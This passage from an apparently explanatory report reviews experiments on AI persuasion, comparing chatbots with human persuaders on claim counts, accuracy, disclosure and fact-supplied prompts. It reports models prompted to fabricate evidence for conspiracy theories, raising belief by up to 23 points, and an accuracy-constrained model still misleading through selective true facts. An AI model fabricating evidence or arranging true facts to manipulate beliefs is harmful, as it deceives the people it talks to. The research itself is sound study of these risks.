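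The unrestricted models still shifted opinions by 4.1 points more than the debaters did. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters in the earlier experiment had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to about the same length and speed, the models' average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their advantage disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

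This fits the idea that people are persuaded by a large amount of information, though the restriction also made the models slower and their messages shorter. Two other results support the idea. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment or of feeling understood. After adjusting for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero.

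Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so no single rate can be compared with the 81% from 2025. If 90% of claims were accurate both with and without the restriction, the restriction would have cut false claims per conversation from 3.7 to 1.2. A company could do the same by setting a word limit, but it would lose some persuasiveness and many true claims.

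In a separate experiment with the charity from the PersuaBot study, Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more real money than professional canvassers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, they gave 17 pence more after talking to Claude and 6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude's prompt asked for concrete facts about what donations achieve, and a charity using such a prompt would have to check that its own records supported those facts.

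### A newer model with the same prompt

By August 2026, there was evidence that a model could persuade people with many claims and few errors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk to GPT-5.6 Terra, using the information prompt from the 2025 study, mainly to test whether disclosure reduces persuasion. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points when labeled as AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also learned that it had instructions to change their minds.

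The researchers used the same fact-checking models and prompts as in 2025. They found 12,681 claims, or 2.01 per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier work. The checker rated 95.7% of the 12,681 claims accurate. The average message therefore contained fewer false claims than before (about 0.09, compared with 0.13), even though it contained nearly three times as many claims overall.

Of the 545 claims that failed, 284 scored exactly 50, right at the cutoff. Without them, the share of inaccurate claims would be about 2% instead of 4.3%. At least one claim failed in 367 of the 1,448 conversations that contained any claims, or 25%. If errors were independent, about 32% of these conversations would have contained at least one, given an average of nearly nine claims each. The lower observed share is consistent with errors clustering and some conversations containing far more claims than others.

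Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the newer model is the most obvious reason for the higher number of claims, but caution that they didn't run a controlled comparison between models. Their caution is justified, because the 2025 study's figure of 0.70 is an average over all its prompts and models, including small models and prompts that didn't ask for facts. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, or roughly 3.5 per message at about seven messages per conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra therefore made fewer claims than the closest earlier model.

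The rise in accuracy is harder to attribute to differences between the studies. With the same prompt, the older model got 62% of its claims right, more than 30 percentage points below the newer model. The newer study used only 60 issues, which the researchers had chosen because people were easy to persuade on them, and its checker searched the web more than a year later. Nobody compared the checker with human fact-checkers again on the new model's messages. These differences seem unlikely to account for such a large gap, and OpenAI's own tests also show that newer models make fewer factual errors.

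The chatbot persuaded people even though its claims were highly accurate. The checker accepted 95.7% of them, so false claims can't have caused most of the 12.6-point shift. That shift isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results because of how the researchers chose the issues.

### Search for the checker, but apparently not for the persuader

All three studies used web search to check claims after the conversations, but none describes a search tool for the persuading models. In the 2026 disclosure study, for example, the researchers' server passed each message to GPT-5.6 Terra and returned its reply, with no retrieval step in between. The models apparently argued from what they had learned in training.

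Unlike most of the advertising studies, which lack a no-retrieval arm, these political studies lack a retrieval arm. They measure how often a persuasive model is wrong without retrieved material, but they can't show how much retrieval would help. Their results also measure factuality, not grounding, because the persuading models weren't given a set of sources that their claims had to match.

Search could have helped the older models a lot. If it had raised GPT-4o's accuracy under the information prompt from 62% to 90%, 25 claims would have included 2.5 false ones instead of 9.5. GPT-5.6 Terra made about 8.5 claims per conversation and only 0.4 of them failed the check, so search could correct much less. A model with search might also find more facts to mention, which could offset some of the gain.

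### Telling the model to be accurate

An instruction to use only true claims is easier to implement than retrieval. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested such an instruction with Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory they chose themselves. A model argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. A separate model with web search later scored the claims, and those below 40 out of 100 counted as false. The persuading models again had no search tool in the published setup.

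In one experiment, the prompt allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In the next, it had to use accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Allowed to invent evidence | Accurate claims only |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Increase in belief | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Decrease in belief | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

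The instruction made the model about 60% less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but had no significant effect on how well it argued against them. The average number of relevant claims per conversation, across arguments for and against, hardly changed (12.6 and 12.0), so the model didn't become more accurate just by making fewer claims.

Part of the drop came from the model not promoting the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could invent evidence.

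Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, and their average age was 59 in the first and 48 in the second. The second prompt also changed two things at once, removing the permission to invent evidence and adding the demand for accuracy. The margins of error don't rule out a loss of up to about 5 points in arguing against the theories. Even so, the result suggests that an accuracy rule makes a seller with a sound case lose much less persuasiveness than one whose main claim is false.

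A mostly accurate conversation could still mislead. In the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores, the model required to be accurate raised belief in the theory by 5.1 points. It could select suggestive facts, leave out context or arrange true statements to imply a false conclusion, as in the "mercury-free" bulb example.

Costello and colleagues then gave four newer models permission to invent evidence for the theories:

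| Model | False claims when told to argue for the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations despite its instructions. Among the other three, the model with the fewest false claims raised belief the most, further evidence that a higher share of false claims doesn't by itself make a model more persuasive. The 40.7% to 88.6% range also shows how much the prompt matters, since a model's accuracy on ordinary questions does little to prevent it from fabricating claims when the prompt allows it.

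### Giving the model the facts

The closest test of a persuasive model supplied with facts used events too recent to be in the model's training data. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The researchers gave a Gemini model a prompt compiled from news reports, which covered what reporters had confirmed, which rumours they had disproved, and what was still unknown. In the Kirk experiment, the model could also search the web, but only to verify facts.

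Among people who believed a conspiracy theory about the event, a conversation with the model lowered belief by 7.0 points more than a chat about cats and dogs did in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. Compared with reading a list of 15 checked facts, the differences were 5.6 and 6.5 points. Supplied facts can therefore support effective persuasion, but most of the effect depended on the conversation.

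Costello and colleagues note that their earlier experiments, published in 2025, identified facts and evidence as key to changing beliefs about older conspiracy theories. Very little was known about the man who shot at Trump, and in that experiment the model relied less on evidence. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked questions and recommended credible sources. Belief fell by about as much as in the Kirk experiment, where more facts were available. A model with few facts can apparently still persuade by admitting that it lacks them, but few advertisers would want copy that does this.

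The study didn't test a version without the supplied facts, and the published results don't include a claim-level accuracy rate. In 34 conversations, however, the model told participants that Kirk had not been murdered. If all of these came from the roughly 1,000 people assigned to discuss the killing, the error affected about 3% of them. The model had learned about Kirk before his death and probably relied on that knowledge instead of the facts in its prompt. This is the reverse of the error in RAG-Stress, because here the document was right and the model's knowledge was out of date. A shop's model could make the same error after a product's price or guarantee changes, even if the new record is in the prompt.
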